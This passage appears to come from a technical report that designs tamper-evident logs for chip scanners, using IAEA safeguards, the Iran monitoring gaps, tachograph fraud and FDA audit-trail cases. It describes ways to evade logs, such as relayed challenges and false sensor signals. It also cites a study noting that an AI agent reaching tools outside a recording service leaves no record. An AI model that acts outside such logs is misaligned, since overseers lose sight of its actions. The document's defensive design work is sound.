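This would help with the clock problem described earlier, where a wafer left scanner A at 10:00 and started on scanner B at 10:10, but drift made the logs show the opposite order. Suppose A issues a root at 10:03 that covers the wafer's record, and B writes that root into its log at 10:05. When B then records the wafer at 10:10, B's record depends on A's root, so the inspector knows that A's record came first, whatever the clocks show.

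Each link also limits when records on both machines could have been made. B could not have predicted A's root, so B's later records must have been made after it existed. Once B's own root is public, A's earlier records must date from before that root was published. An operator who rolled A back would also have to roll back B and every other machine that had recorded A's roots.

As with the shared counters described earlier, the linked machines should have different owners, preferably in rival countries. The governments could pass the roots between plants, so no plant would have to accept a direct connection from a competitor. The hourly chained roots alone would reveal nothing about a competitor's output.

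## Nuclear safeguards cameras and inspector challenges: proving that a record is fresh

Roots are published on a schedule, so an operator knows when the logging unit must be running. An inspector can check at other times by sending the unit a random number and requiring an immediate signed reply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear plants, has long relied on recording devices that it must leave in other states' buildings. Its reports on Iran since 2021 show how much information inspectors can lose when such devices stop recording.

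### Cameras and seals in another state's plant

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material at intervals. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has touched it, so the inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The IAEA calls this unbroken evidence "continuity of knowledge". Around 2011 the agency had about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites, according to its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*.

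The cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than film (IAEA Bulletin, 2016). The agency sets the interval between pictures well below the shortest time in which anyone could remove the item. A removal should then appear in at least two pictures, which is enough to show which way the item went.

Each camera signs its pictures inside a housing that reveals tampering. The current model keeps its sensitive parts in an electronically sealed core. It uses public-key cryptography, so the agency can share a camera with another inspectorate or the state itself. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, dated the model's first use to 2010 and expected the agency to need a successor from 2025. A scanner could easily outlast a logging unit with a similar service life.

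An electronic seal has a fibre-optic cable that loops through a lid or door. A battery-powered circuit in the seal monitors the loop and logs every opening and closing. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, cryptography protects the seal's identity and data. Inspectors can read the seal on site or, in some cases, remotely.

The devices also send data about their own condition, which the agency calls state-of-health data. Regular reports let the agency notice a fault or tampering early enough to act. ASML's connection monitoring serves much the same purpose for maintenance, and heartbeat records would serve it for a scanner's log.

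*Containment and Surveillance* (2021), a chapter from the European safeguards research association ESARDA, requires a device to work without failure while inspectors are away, which might be three months. One multi-camera system in the IAEA's handbook has backup power for about 48 hours. A portable camera can run on batteries for 100 days, and its memory card holds up to 150,000 pictures. At one picture a minute, the card would fill after 104 days, about when the batteries would run out. Cameras that transmit their pictures also store copies internally, so a network failure delays the evidence without destroying it. A scanner's logging unit could easily do the same, since three months of records at full production (432,000 records) would fit on a memory card.

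Some sites also need battery-powered lights. Without them, a plant operator could blind a camera by switching off the lights, and the black pictures would still carry valid signatures.

Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the agency often uses two devices that don't share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. A scanner could similarly use the logging unit and the separate field counter proposed earlier, preferably from different manufacturers.

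### The monitoring gap in Iran

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring. The monitoring included cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. On 23 February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring, though its basic agreement with the IAEA stayed in force.

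Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had arranged a stopgap, which the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes. The cameras would keep recording for three months, but the agency would not see the data. A later IAEA report (2021) adds that the storage media would carry both Iranian and IAEA seals. If Iran returned to the 2015 agreement, the agency could open the media and reconstruct what it had missed.

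In May, Iran and the agency agreed to continue for another month. When that month ended, Iran gave no official answer about what would happen next, and the agency had only informal indications that the cameras were still running. Equipment that doesn't transmit needs servicing every three months, and that deadline passed in late August.

By then the agency had also lost its view of a workshop at Karaj. Iran removed four cameras there after an incident on 23 June. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's recorder and storage medium were missing. Iran International reported that the agency and Western governments asked Iran to explain, at first without success. In December an unnamed Iranian official said that sabotage had destroyed the storage device, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects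 IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*.

Karaj made parts for about 170 centrifuges between August and November, according to officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Arms Control Association, *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*). No IAEA cameras were running there at the time. Iran let the agency install new ones in December, under a deal that let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera first (IAEA, 2021). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said other countries routinely make such checks. A scanner operator would reasonably want the same right to examine a logging unit before it enters the plant.

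On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove the extra equipment, and the next day inspectors began taking down 27 cameras and two measuring systems. In its report of 9 June, the IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. In its September 2022 report, after 12 weeks of interruption, it expected "considerable challenges" even if Iran handed over complete and accurate records. By September 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate Iran had produced.

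In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors and lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Its last estimate was 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but further attacks stopped their work in February 2026. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. It had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the preceding months.

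In the most recent reports, from November 2026, the agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning and inspectors have never been inside. They don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Iran says talks on monitoring can't proceed while the United States threatens further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

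The interruptions differ in what inspectors could still recover:

| Period | State of the evidence | Prospect of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Cameras recorded, but the data stayed in Iran under seal | Possible in large part if Iran released the data |
| Karaj, June to December 2021 | No cameras running, and one storage device missing | Incomplete |
| From June 2022 | No extra cameras anywhere | None for the production of centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate |
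| From June 2025 | No access to the bombed plants | Possible for uranium that inspectors can find and measure |

### What a gap proves

According to the IAEA's glossary, an anomaly in a camera's or seal's data does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. Inspectors settle the question by measuring the material again. Likewise, a gap in a scanner log shows that the inspector has lost knowledge but does not show a violation. In Iran, the causes of gaps in monitoring included a political decision, an incident that Iran blamed on saboteurs, and a bombing campaign. A scanner operator could also lose a logging unit in an attack by someone else.

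In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that, without reports and access, it would not be able to conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted, but it did not accuse Iran of diverting any.

A scanner resembles the centrifuge workshop more than the uranium store, because exposures leave nothing in the machine for an inspector to weigh. The inspector's best substitute is to compare the running total of exposed fields before and after the gap, as in the outage record proposed earlier. If the field counter is lost too, the inspector can examine reticles, resist deliveries and wafer stocks, but these give only a rough estimate of how much the scanner was used.

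The parties should decide on the response to a gap before one occurs, since afterwards each will favour the interpretation that suits it. For the example scanner, the rules might be:

| Length of gap | Most passes it could hide | Operator's duty | Inspector's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 200 | Explain the cause within a day | Compare the field totals |
| 1 to 48 hours | 9,600 | Provide repair records and access to the unit | Visit within a week |
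| Over 48 hours | 4,800 more each day | Stop the scanner until the inspector arrives | Replace the unit and record new starting totals |

If nobody can establish what happened, the gap counts as full production under the earlier rule. An operator could therefore lose part of a production quota even if nobody proves dishonesty. The three to four weeks that the IAEA thought it might bridge in 2022 would be far too long here, because an EUV scanner could print the dozen critical layers of 8,400 to 11,200 wafers in that time.

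An agreement also needs a reliable starting point. Crisis Group reported Grossi's remark in June 2022 that nobody could enter an agreement "without knowing what your baseline is". For a scanner, the baseline would be the field total and the log head that the inspector reads on the first day.

Karaj also shows that although a seal can reveal that someone has opened a storage device, it can't recover a device that has disappeared. Published log heads can prove that the lost records existed, but can't replace them. A scanner's logging unit should therefore send a copy of its records abroad every day, encrypted so that the operator and the inspector can decrypt it only together. The operator's secrets would stay as safe as under Iran's two seals, and a fire or an attack would destroy at most one day of records.

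Comparing records quickly can prevent some disputes. The IAEA's glossary describes a near-real-time system that matches events an operator declares with events the agency's sensors detect, then notifies the operator that an irreversible step, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel, may go ahead. In a chip plant, the irreversible step would be etching, because the plant can strip and re-expose resist before then. Each lot could wait at the etching machine until the inspector's system had received the lot's exposure records. This would catch missing records only for lots that went through a monitored etching machine.

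### A challenge to the logging unit, step by step

Under the stopgap in Iran, the agency was unsure for months whether its own cameras were running. With a working connection, an inspector could find out within seconds by sending the camera a challenge. No published design includes such a challenge for a scanner, but the nonce and monotonic counter described earlier are enough to build one.

Suppose the inspector challenges the example scanner just after record 28. The unit has signed 28 exposure records, three records for the starts and ends of lots, and a heartbeat at midnight, so its signature counter is at 32.

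1. At 00:08:10 the inspector's computer generates a random 256-bit number, signs it and sends it to the unit.
2. The unit checks the inspector's signature. This stops the operator from filling the log with false challenges.
3. The unit creates a challenge record that contains the nonce, the current log head, the new counter value and the time.
4. The unit signs the record, writes it into the log and raises the counter, and only then sends the signed record to the inspector.
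5. The inspector checks the answer.
6. The inspector later reads the full log and confirms that it contains every challenge.

The answer and the checks would look like this:

| Item in the answer | Value | Inspector's check |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The number just sent | Matches exactly |
| Log head | Hash of the record before the challenge | Extends the last head the inspector holds |
| Signature counter | 33 | Higher than in any earlier answer |
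| Time | 00:08:11 | Between sending and receipt, within the clock's permitted error |
| Unit's signature | Covers all of the above | Valid under the registered public key |

To check the log head, the inspector needs the records since the last one or a short consistency proof.

If the operator answers with last month's log, every signature in it is valid, but none covers the new nonce. Only the unit can sign the nonce, and it signs the current head and counter along with it. After a month at full production, the counter will have risen by at least 158,400, so the operator can't pass off the old log as current. Restoring last month's copy of the unit's storage first doesn't help, because that doesn't roll back the monotonic counter.

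Without the nonce, the time in the answer would not prove that the answer is fresh. Last week, an operator could have set the unit's clock a week ahead and collected an answer with today's date. A public random number could also rule that out, but it is published at a known time, so it can't surprise the operator.

Writing the nonce into the log also guards against an operator who keeps two versions of it. If the operator answers challenges from one version and later hands over the other, the inspector will find that the second lacks the challenge records.

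### Relayed answers, moved units and delays

A valid answer identifies the unit that signed it but not its location. The operator could receive the challenge at the registered plant, *relay* it to the real unit in another city and send back the reply. Timing the reply might not expose the relay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a unit 1,000 kilometres away adds only 10 milliseconds to the round trip. The old smartcard that Levin and colleagues tested took 230 milliseconds to sign, and small variations in signing time and network traffic could hide the added delay.

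An inspector on site can measure distance much more accurately with a method called distance bounding. The unit prepares its secret responses in advance, so it can reply to a rapid series of one-bit challenges with almost no computation. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a microsecond must come from less than 150 metres away. The method needs special circuits in the unit. A simpler test is to disconnect every cable except the inspector's, shield the unit from radio signals, and check whether it still responds.

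The operator might also move the unit to a workbench in the same building, where it would keep answering challenges while the scanner ran without it. A fibre-optic seal looped through the unit and the scanner's frame would record the separation. The inspector should challenge the seal too, because the operator could otherwise replay its old readings.

The operator can also defeat the test without a relay, by delaying the answer. If the rules allow an hour to answer, the operator can leave the unit switched off, expose 200 unrecorded wafers an hour, and start the unit only when a challenge arrives. The challenge would detect nothing, although the restart record and the missing heartbeats would show this later. A one-minute limit leaves time for only three wafers between the challenge and the deadline, but it would cause more false alarms, so the plant should have a second network connection.

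The signing time in a late answer helps to locate the delay. Suppose the inspector sends a challenge at 10:00 and the answer arrives at 11:00. If the unit signed it at 10:00, the unit was running and something held up the reply. If the unit signed it at 11:00, the inspector doesn't know what the unit did during that hour, and should check the hour's heartbeats and field totals first. Both conclusions depend on the unit's clock being right.

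### How many challenges are enough

Suppose the logging unit is unavailable for a fraction *q* of the month. A challenge at a random moment finds it available with probability 1 − *q*. If *n* challenges are independent, all of them find it available with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the inspector catches at least one absence with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a unit is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 unannounced challenges finds it unavailable is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. In a 30-day month, that unit would be unavailable for 72 hours, long enough for 14,400 passes.

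| Time unavailable | Passes possible in that time | 20 challenges | 60 challenges | 300 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,440 | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5 per cent | 7,200 | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 per cent | 14,400 | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Challenges cost almost nothing, so 300 a month, or ten a day, would be reasonable.

The formula holds whether the unit is absent for one long stretch or many short ones, but only if the operator can't predict the challenges. Twenty challenges that always arrive at noon will never catch a unit that is absent only at night. A fixed monthly number is also a mistake, because an operator who has counted 20 challenges knows that no more will come that month. The inspector could instead decide at random each hour whether to send a challenge at some moment in that hour, with a 1 in 36 chance of sending one. This still averages 20 challenges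 a month, and would catch a continuous 72-hour absence with a probability of about 87 per cent.

Untampered units will also miss challenges. If network faults make each unit unavailable 1 per cent of the time, 20 challenges a month will produce at least one miss for 18 per cent of units. For the 314 EUV machines that ASML counts as operating, that would be about 57 machines a month. A single miss should therefore lead to an explanation under the rules for short gaps, but several misses are stronger grounds for suspicion. Suppose the inspector sends 60 challenges a month and visits after three or more misses. If misses are independent, a unit with 1 per cent downtime would trigger a visit in about 2 per cent of months, and one with 10 per cent downtime in about 95 per cent. Genuine outages often last for hours, so the inspector should count several misses in one outage as a single event.

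All these figures give the chance of detecting an absent logging unit, not an unrecorded exposure. A unit that the operator has disconnected from the scanner will still answer every challenge correctly, as long as it keeps its power and network connection.

### Challenging the scanner itself

Nuclear safeguards cameras have a similar weakness. In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States point out that signing begins inside the camera, so it can't reveal a photograph that someone has placed in front of the lens. They were designing a system in which mirrors carry the picture from a radioactive area to a camera several metres away. That long path gives an intruder more places to insert a false scene.

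They propose shining spots of light unpredictably into the scene and checking that the same spots appear in the picture. The light works like a nonce, but it passes through the physical path that the signature doesn't cover. In a laboratory mock-up with a path of about two metres, they used LEDs of four wavelengths and could see a blue spot on a toolbox in a brightly lit room. They had not yet automated spot detection.

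For a scanner, the inspector could choose a random number of fields, say 37, and require the operator to expose exactly that many on a test wafer within a few minutes. The unit should then log a wafer with 37 fields, and the separate field counter should rise by 37. A unit disconnected from the scanner would log nothing. The test would use one wafer and about 18 seconds of scanner time.

A remote test is weaker than one in which an inspector counts the fields on the developed wafer, because an operator who can imitate the scanner's signals could feed the unit 37 false exposures. The operator could also reconnect the unit within the few minutes allowed, pass the test and disconnect it again. If reconnecting takes longer than that, for example because the operator has to break and replace a seal, the sampling formula also applies to the connection, and twenty random tests would have an 88 per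 cent chance of catching a scanner that ran disconnected for a tenth of the month.

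## Machines that ran outside their own logs: lorry tachographs and drug-testing laboratories

Random test exposures show whether the logging unit is connected to the scanner at the moments the inspector picks. For the rest of the month the inspector relies on the log, and a log cannot show that the machine never ran unrecorded. Police who check lorry drivers' hours and officials who inspect drug-testing laboratories have faced the same problem for years.

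### One log, two histories

In the running example, the scanner could stand idle for the ten minutes after record 28, or the operator could disconnect the logging unit, stop the separate field counter proposed earlier, and print 33 wafers in that time. The unit would then sign the same record 29 in either case, so the inspector would receive the same log.

Any check on the log is a procedure that takes the log as its input and accepts or rejects it. The input is identical in the two histories, so the answer is too. An inspector who wants to reject the second history must also reject the first, and so accuse an operator who did nothing wrong. Adding chance to the procedure doesn't help. If it raises an alarm with probability *p* when it reads this log, then

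P(alarm, given hidden wafers and this log) = P(alarm, given an idle scanner and this log) = *p*.

A check that flagged 90 per cent of the operators who hid wafers in this way would also flag 90 per cent of the honest operators whose logs were identical to theirs.

The input can include published roots, witnesses' cosignatures, outside timestamps and answers to nonces. All of these depend on what the logging unit wrote, and the unit received the same signals in both histories. They can establish that the records are authentic and in order and that nobody has removed any, but not that the log is complete. *No Decision Without a Record* quotes the person who wrote a draft internet standard on records for AI agents as saying that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

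The argument assumes only that the scanner can print a wafer without changing anything the logging unit receives. An engineer can prevent this by making the scanner wait for each wafer's record. An inspector can instead look for evidence outside the log that differs depending on whether the wafer was printed. Regulators of lorries and laboratories have mostly had to rely on such outside evidence.

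### Lorries that rest while they are moving

European Union rules normally limit a lorry driver to nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after at most four and a half hours. A tachograph records whether the driver keeps to these limits. Digital tachographs have been compulsory in new lorries since May 2006. A sensor at the gearbox detects motion and sends an encrypted signal along a cable to a unit in the cab, which stores the driving times and signs the data that inspectors download.

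Police found drivers using magnets and other devices to distort the sensor's signal, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). Some firms sold products for this purpose. When the signal is distorted in this way, the tachograph logs a rest while the lorry is on the motorway, and its signature on the false record is genuine. European police organisations estimated that such interference made up about 30 per cent of tachograph offences. Another 40 per cent involved the smartcards that identify the driver, for instance when a driver used someone else's card.

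Nobody knows how common tachograph manipulation is. In 2007 and 2008, inspectors found about 300,000 tachograph offences in nine million roadside checks, or roughly 3 per cent. European police organisations told the European Commission informally that the British authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 per cent of their roadside checks. For 2021 and 2022, the Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) attributes 6 per cent of roadside offences to tachograph manipulation and misuse, up from 4 per cent in the previous two years. At the reported offence rate, that is about 92,000 cases. Inspectors stopped 3.56 million vehicles in those two years, and their roadside and office checks together covered 4.7 per cent of drivers' working days, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024).

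The national figures vary too much to reflect drivers' behaviour alone. Manipulation and misuse made up 39 per cent of roadside offences in Malta, but Malta checked only 22 vehicles. The Dutch share was 35 per cent. Over the same period the Netherlands raised the proportion of its checks at company premises from 14 to 69 per cent, and its overall offence rate more than quadrupled. In Spain, a week of checks on 26,189 lorries and buses in February 2026 led to 257 sanctions for tachograph misuse or manipulation, about one for every 100 vehicles checked, according to Particle.news' *Spain's Truck-and-Bus Checks Cite 5,706 Drivers After 26,189 Inspections*.

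Even a change in the detection rate over time is hard to interpret. A Dutch inspector quoted in trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation* says 5 to 30 per cent of inspections detect manipulation. The rate rises when inspectors discover the latest technique and falls when drivers adopt a new one. A low rate may therefore mean that few drivers are cheating, or that inspectors don't yet know what to look for.

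The EU's main technical response was to add a second measurement. A 2009 amendment required better resistance to magnets and required new tachographs to compare the sensor's signal with motion data from an independent source, such as satellite positioning or another moving part of the vehicle. On newer lorries this second signal may come from the anti-lock brakes, according to the SOE trade article *Do you feel lucky*. If a driver interferes with only the main sensor, the two sets of motion data contradict each other, so a false rest produces the same log as a real one only if the driver falsifies both signals so that they agree.

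Later rules added more data that can contradict a false record. New lorries have needed a "smart" tachograph since June 2019. A second version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, automatically records border crossings and the lorry's position during loading and unloading. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes how inspectors can read this version remotely and decide which lorries to stop. ENISA's *Digital tachograph motion sensor PP clarifications* (2025) explains the motion sensor's own security requirements for those who certify it.

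The Commission expected the 2009 changes to make manipulation harder but not impossible. Penalties have not ended manipulation either, although trans.info reports that deliberate interference can carry up to five years in prison in Italy. The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested two drivers in November 2026 on suspicion of falsifying records, after a roadside inspection of their lorry.

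Installation was another weak point. Approved workshops fit and seal the sensors. When the EU introduced digital tachographs, authorities tried to exclude workshops with a history of fraud, which made up an estimated 30 per cent of those that had serviced the older type. Fake seals were also easy to buy online. An inspector who wants to trust a scanner's logging unit should therefore attend its installation and bring the seals.

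### Drug tests outside the audit trail

Drug manufacturers must test samples of their products. Their laboratory instruments can keep an audit trail, an automatic record of who did what and when. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compare these trails with the company's other records.

At Ava Inc., a manufacturer in Illinois, the audit trail of an infrared instrument showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025. The laboratory's testing records and the instrument's daily usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on it that week, according to FDA's warning letter *Ava Inc* (2026). An analyst said that the system crashed frequently, which may fully explain the gap. Either way, the inspectors could see the problem only because the laboratory had kept a second record. If staff had also left the usage log blank, the audit trail would have looked like that of an unused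 instrument.

The laboratory also labelled some real tests as equipment checks. Analysts ran "trial injections" of product samples through chromatographs, instruments that separate a drug into its components and measure them. In one case the trial results were outside the permitted range. The analyst repeated the test, got a result within the range and reported only that one. The company's written procedure described trial injections as for information only and not part of the raw data.

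The company told FDA that the trial injections verified the condition of the system. FDA did not accept this, partly because a company must retain and review all data from analysing product samples. FDA asked for an independent review of every trial injection in the past five years. Here too the evidence came from another record, the system's activity log, which listed runs from a trial position over almost two years.

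Other laboratories had no working audit trail for some of their tests. Ofni Systems' *Warning letter no audit trail function was enabled* reproduces a letter about a server folder named "Test", from which analysts could delete data. Without an audit trail, the company could not establish what they had run, who had run it or when they had deleted it. Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER*, a summary of FDA's letter to Adamson Analytical Laboratories, reports that instruments there operated without active audit trails from April 2018 to February 2021.

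A working audit trail does reveal deletions. In a case reproduced in Ofni Systems' *Warning letter failure to maintain complete data*, the laboratory's procedure called for six injections of a standard sample. The records for 5 January 2016 showed seven, and the audit trail showed that someone had permanently deleted the seventh. The inspectors could find the deleted test because the instrument had recorded it.

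Warning letters cover only the companies that FDA caught, so they can't be used to estimate how common these practices are. But they show that regulators treat completeness as a separate duty. FDA told Ava to keep records that are complete as well as accurate, original and made at the time, and referred the company to its guidance on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*.

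### Four ways to misuse a scanner

An operator could keep wafers out of a scanner's log, or hide their purpose, in similar ways. No public source describes anyone doing this to deceive an inspector, so these are possibilities inferred from the other cases:

| Method | What the log would show | Closest parallel | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in a service mode that does not report wafers | An idle scanner, or one under repair | The "Test" folder | A logging unit that takes its signal from hardware active in every mode |
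| Bypassing or replacing the scanner's controller | An idle scanner | Sales that never reach the till | Seals on the controls, and inspections of them |
| Sending false signals to an honest logging unit | An idle scanner, or permitted work | The tachograph's motion sensor | A second field counter that measures something different |
| Labelling production as maintenance | Every wafer, with a false purpose | Trial injections | A rule that every wafer counts, whatever its label |

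The agreement can't ban service modes, because engineers need them to align and repair the machine. It could require the logging unit to keep recording in every mode, and the manufacturer could confirm how long each service visit lasted. Replacing the controller would take far more skill, but a state with experienced scanner engineers might manage it.

False signals are the most worrying of the four for a quota on particular chips. The operator could send the unit believable signals for memory-chip exposures while the scanner printed AI chips. The number of wafers might even be correct, in which case a second counter would match the log and the inspector would have to examine reticles or finished wafers to discover the substitution.

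Mislabelled production is different because the exposures are in the log. FDA's approach to trial injections suggests that it would be sensible to make the operator account for every exposed wafer, whatever the reason for the exposure. Suppose the log lists 500 maintenance wafers in a month. The inspector could ask to see them, or proof that the plant stripped or scrapped them. If the plant can account for only 300, the other 200 may have continued through production. The operator could still print test wafers to replace the missing ones, but this would use scanner time and leave more records.

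### Making each exposure wait for its record

The best reply to the argument about two histories is to make it impossible for the scanner to expose a wafer before the logging unit has stored the record. The interlock proposed earlier is meant to do this. *No Decision Without a Record* is a November 2026 study of the same principle in a service that approves or refuses actions by AI agents. The service handles each request in a fixed order:

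1. It checks the request against the customer's rules and reaches a decision.
2. It adds a record of the decision to a hash chain in a database.
3. It waits for the database to confirm that the record is on disk.
4. It sends the decision. If an earlier step has failed, it sends an error message instead.

Under the strict setting, called "fail-closed", an agent can act only after it receives a recorded approval.

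The study tested the service under 13 kinds of deliberately caused fault, including database crashes, broken network connections and a full disk, and without faults for comparison. Across 70 runs, a test program sent 155,946 requests and kept its own list of the answers. Clients received 125,112 decisions, and the chain contained exactly one record of each.

To confirm that this comparison could detect a loss, the author also tested a weakened version in which the database reported a record as saved before it was on disk. Across five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared when the database crashed, at least one in each run. All five hash chains still passed verification because each had lost only its newest entries, so the loss was visible only in the test program's separate list.

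The computation required would be no obstacle for a scanner. Storing the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second with short delays. The example scanner needs one record every 18 seconds, or fewer than six a second if it records every exposure. The measurements come from a single laptop, but the margin is wide enough for much slower hardware.

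Lost production would cost much more. During most of the faults the service refused almost every request, and a scanner with the same rule would stop whenever its logging unit could not store a record. An operator would want an exception, and the tested product has one enabled by default. If no answer arrives, the agent acts anyway and leaves a marker recording that it did. In a scanner, that exception would let the operator keep printing wafers after making the logging unit fail, so the operator must not be able to switch it on.

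A stored permission also doesn't prove that the action followed. In the fault tests, 287 requests had records although the client never received an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's normal two-second limit, when an agent would have stopped waiting. A scanner should therefore write one record before each wafer and another afterwards that includes the number of fields it exposed. Otherwise an operator could claim that some of the recorded wafers never went through the machine.

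The study assumes that every action passes through the service and that the operator is honest. If an agent reaches its tools by another route, the service never receives the request and so can't record it. Similarly, a scanner's log can be guaranteed to include every exposure started through the interlocked controller, but no others. An operator with a replacement controller could start exposures without using the interlocked one, and the log would again match that of an idle machine.

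The interlock would still be worth having, because altering the scanner's controls is harder than unplugging a cable. The designer could make the interlock even harder to bypass by putting the check inside the light source, which would fire only after receiving a signed permission for that wafer. The operator would then need to modify or replace the light source as well. That would be extremely difficult for an EUV machine, but less so for an immersion scanner, because several companies make suitable lasers.

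### How much production idle time could hide

If inspectors can't rule out exposures outside the log, they can at least calculate the largest number that would fit:

hidden passes ≤ the scanner's full capacity − recorded passes.

Suppose the log shows the example scanner idle for 10 per cent of a week and working at full speed for the rest. The idle time is 16.8 hours, enough for 3,360 wafer passes at 200 an hour. If each finished wafer needs 20 passes on this scanner, the operator could have made 168 hidden wafers. At that rate, 1,000 secret wafers would take six weeks. The result depends on how much of the work the plant does on other machines:

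| Passes each wafer needs on this scanner | Hidden wafers in a week | Hidden wafers in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (critical layers on an EUV machine) | 280 | 14,560 |
| 20 | 168 | 8,736 |
| 48 (critical layers on an immersion scanner, four passes each) | 70 | 3,640 |
| 80 (all layers) | 42 | 2,184 |

The calculation also depends on knowing the scanner's true top speed. If the machine could process 275 wafers an hour, its weekly capacity would be 46,200 passes instead of 33,600. Subtracting the 30,240 recorded passes would leave room for 15,960 hidden ones, almost five times the 3,360 possible at the lower capacity. An operator who controlled the signals to the logging unit could fit some of these between the recorded wafers, so inspectors should measure the top speed themselves.

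Under the formula, the recorded passes and the largest possible number of hidden passes always add up to the scanner's full capacity. If the records are true, a log with 30,240 passes proves that the scanner made at least that many. Without other evidence, it can't prove that the scanner stayed below a weekly limit of, say, 32,000.

Heartbeat records don't reduce the 3,360 passes, because a unit that the operator had disconnected from the scanner would still write all 67 or so heartbeats due in the 16.8 hours.

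The missing evidence is an independent physical measurement that changes when the scanner prints and reaches the inspector by a route the operator does not control. Possible sources are electricity use, laser pulses and wear found during servicing. If such a measurement proved that the scanner had no power for 12 of the 16.8 idle hours, the other 4.8 hours would still be enough for 960 hidden passes, or 48 wafers at 20 passes each. If it instead gave the week's total exposures to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be at most 336 passes, or about 17 wafers.

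## A complete log protocol for one scanner, tested against each forgery

An outside measurement can limit how much hidden production fits into a scanner's idle time, but only if the operator can't rewrite the log that shows when the scanner was idle. The design below combines the methods from the earlier cases into one such log. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have published or built one for a scanner. It assumes that the logging unit created its own signing key, that the inspector has registered the public key, and that the casing and seals reveal tampering. It omits the interlock because many existing scanners may not support one.

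### What the unit writes

| Record | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure record | After each wafer | Header: record number, time, fields exposed, running field total, hash of the previous record's header, hash of the body. Body: lot, wafer, reticle, settings, purpose, random number |
| Lot record | Start and end of each lot | Lot number, field total |
| Final block | End of every 15-minute epoch, even an idle one | Epoch number, exposures in the epoch, hardware counter, field total, latest public random number |
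| Start record | Whenever the unit powers up | Hardware counter, last stored log head, field total, length of the unobserved period |
| Challenge record | When the inspector sends a nonce | Nonce, log head, hardware counter, time |

The unit must encode each record as bytes in exactly one way, because "100" and "100.0" mean the same thing but have different hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* solves this with a strict form of CBOR, a compact data format, that fixes the order of the fields and how numbers are written.

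The hardware counter rises by one at each final block and each start. After each final block, the unit sends the new log head to five governments, which act as outside holders. An operator could delay these reports, so a head that arrives more than a minute late counts as missing until the operator explains the delay.

With heads exported every 15 minutes, up to 50 wafer records are open to truncation. A shorter epoch would reduce that number but wear out the counter sooner:

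| Epoch | Wafer records open to truncation | Signatures on final blocks, per day | Life of a TPM counter, low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 4.8 MB | 208 days |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 953 kB | 2.9 years |
| 15 minutes | 50 | 318 kB | 8.6 years |
| 1 hour | 200 | 79 kB | 34 years |

The sizes assume ML-DSA-65, a standard *post-quantum* signature, meaning one designed to withstand quantum computers. Each signature is 3,309 bytes long.

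Signing only the 96 final blocks would authenticate every record in a completed epoch, because the chain links them all. But if the power failed during an epoch, the operator could rewrite as many as 50 unsigned records before restarting the unit. The unit should therefore sign each wafer record as well. The 4,800 daily signatures, at 3,309 bytes each, would take up about 15.9 MB a day, or 5.8 GB a year. The records would add about 2.5 MB a day if they averaged 512 bytes, as in *Agent Flight Recorder*. An ordinary disk could hold decades of records and signatures.

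### The verifier's checks

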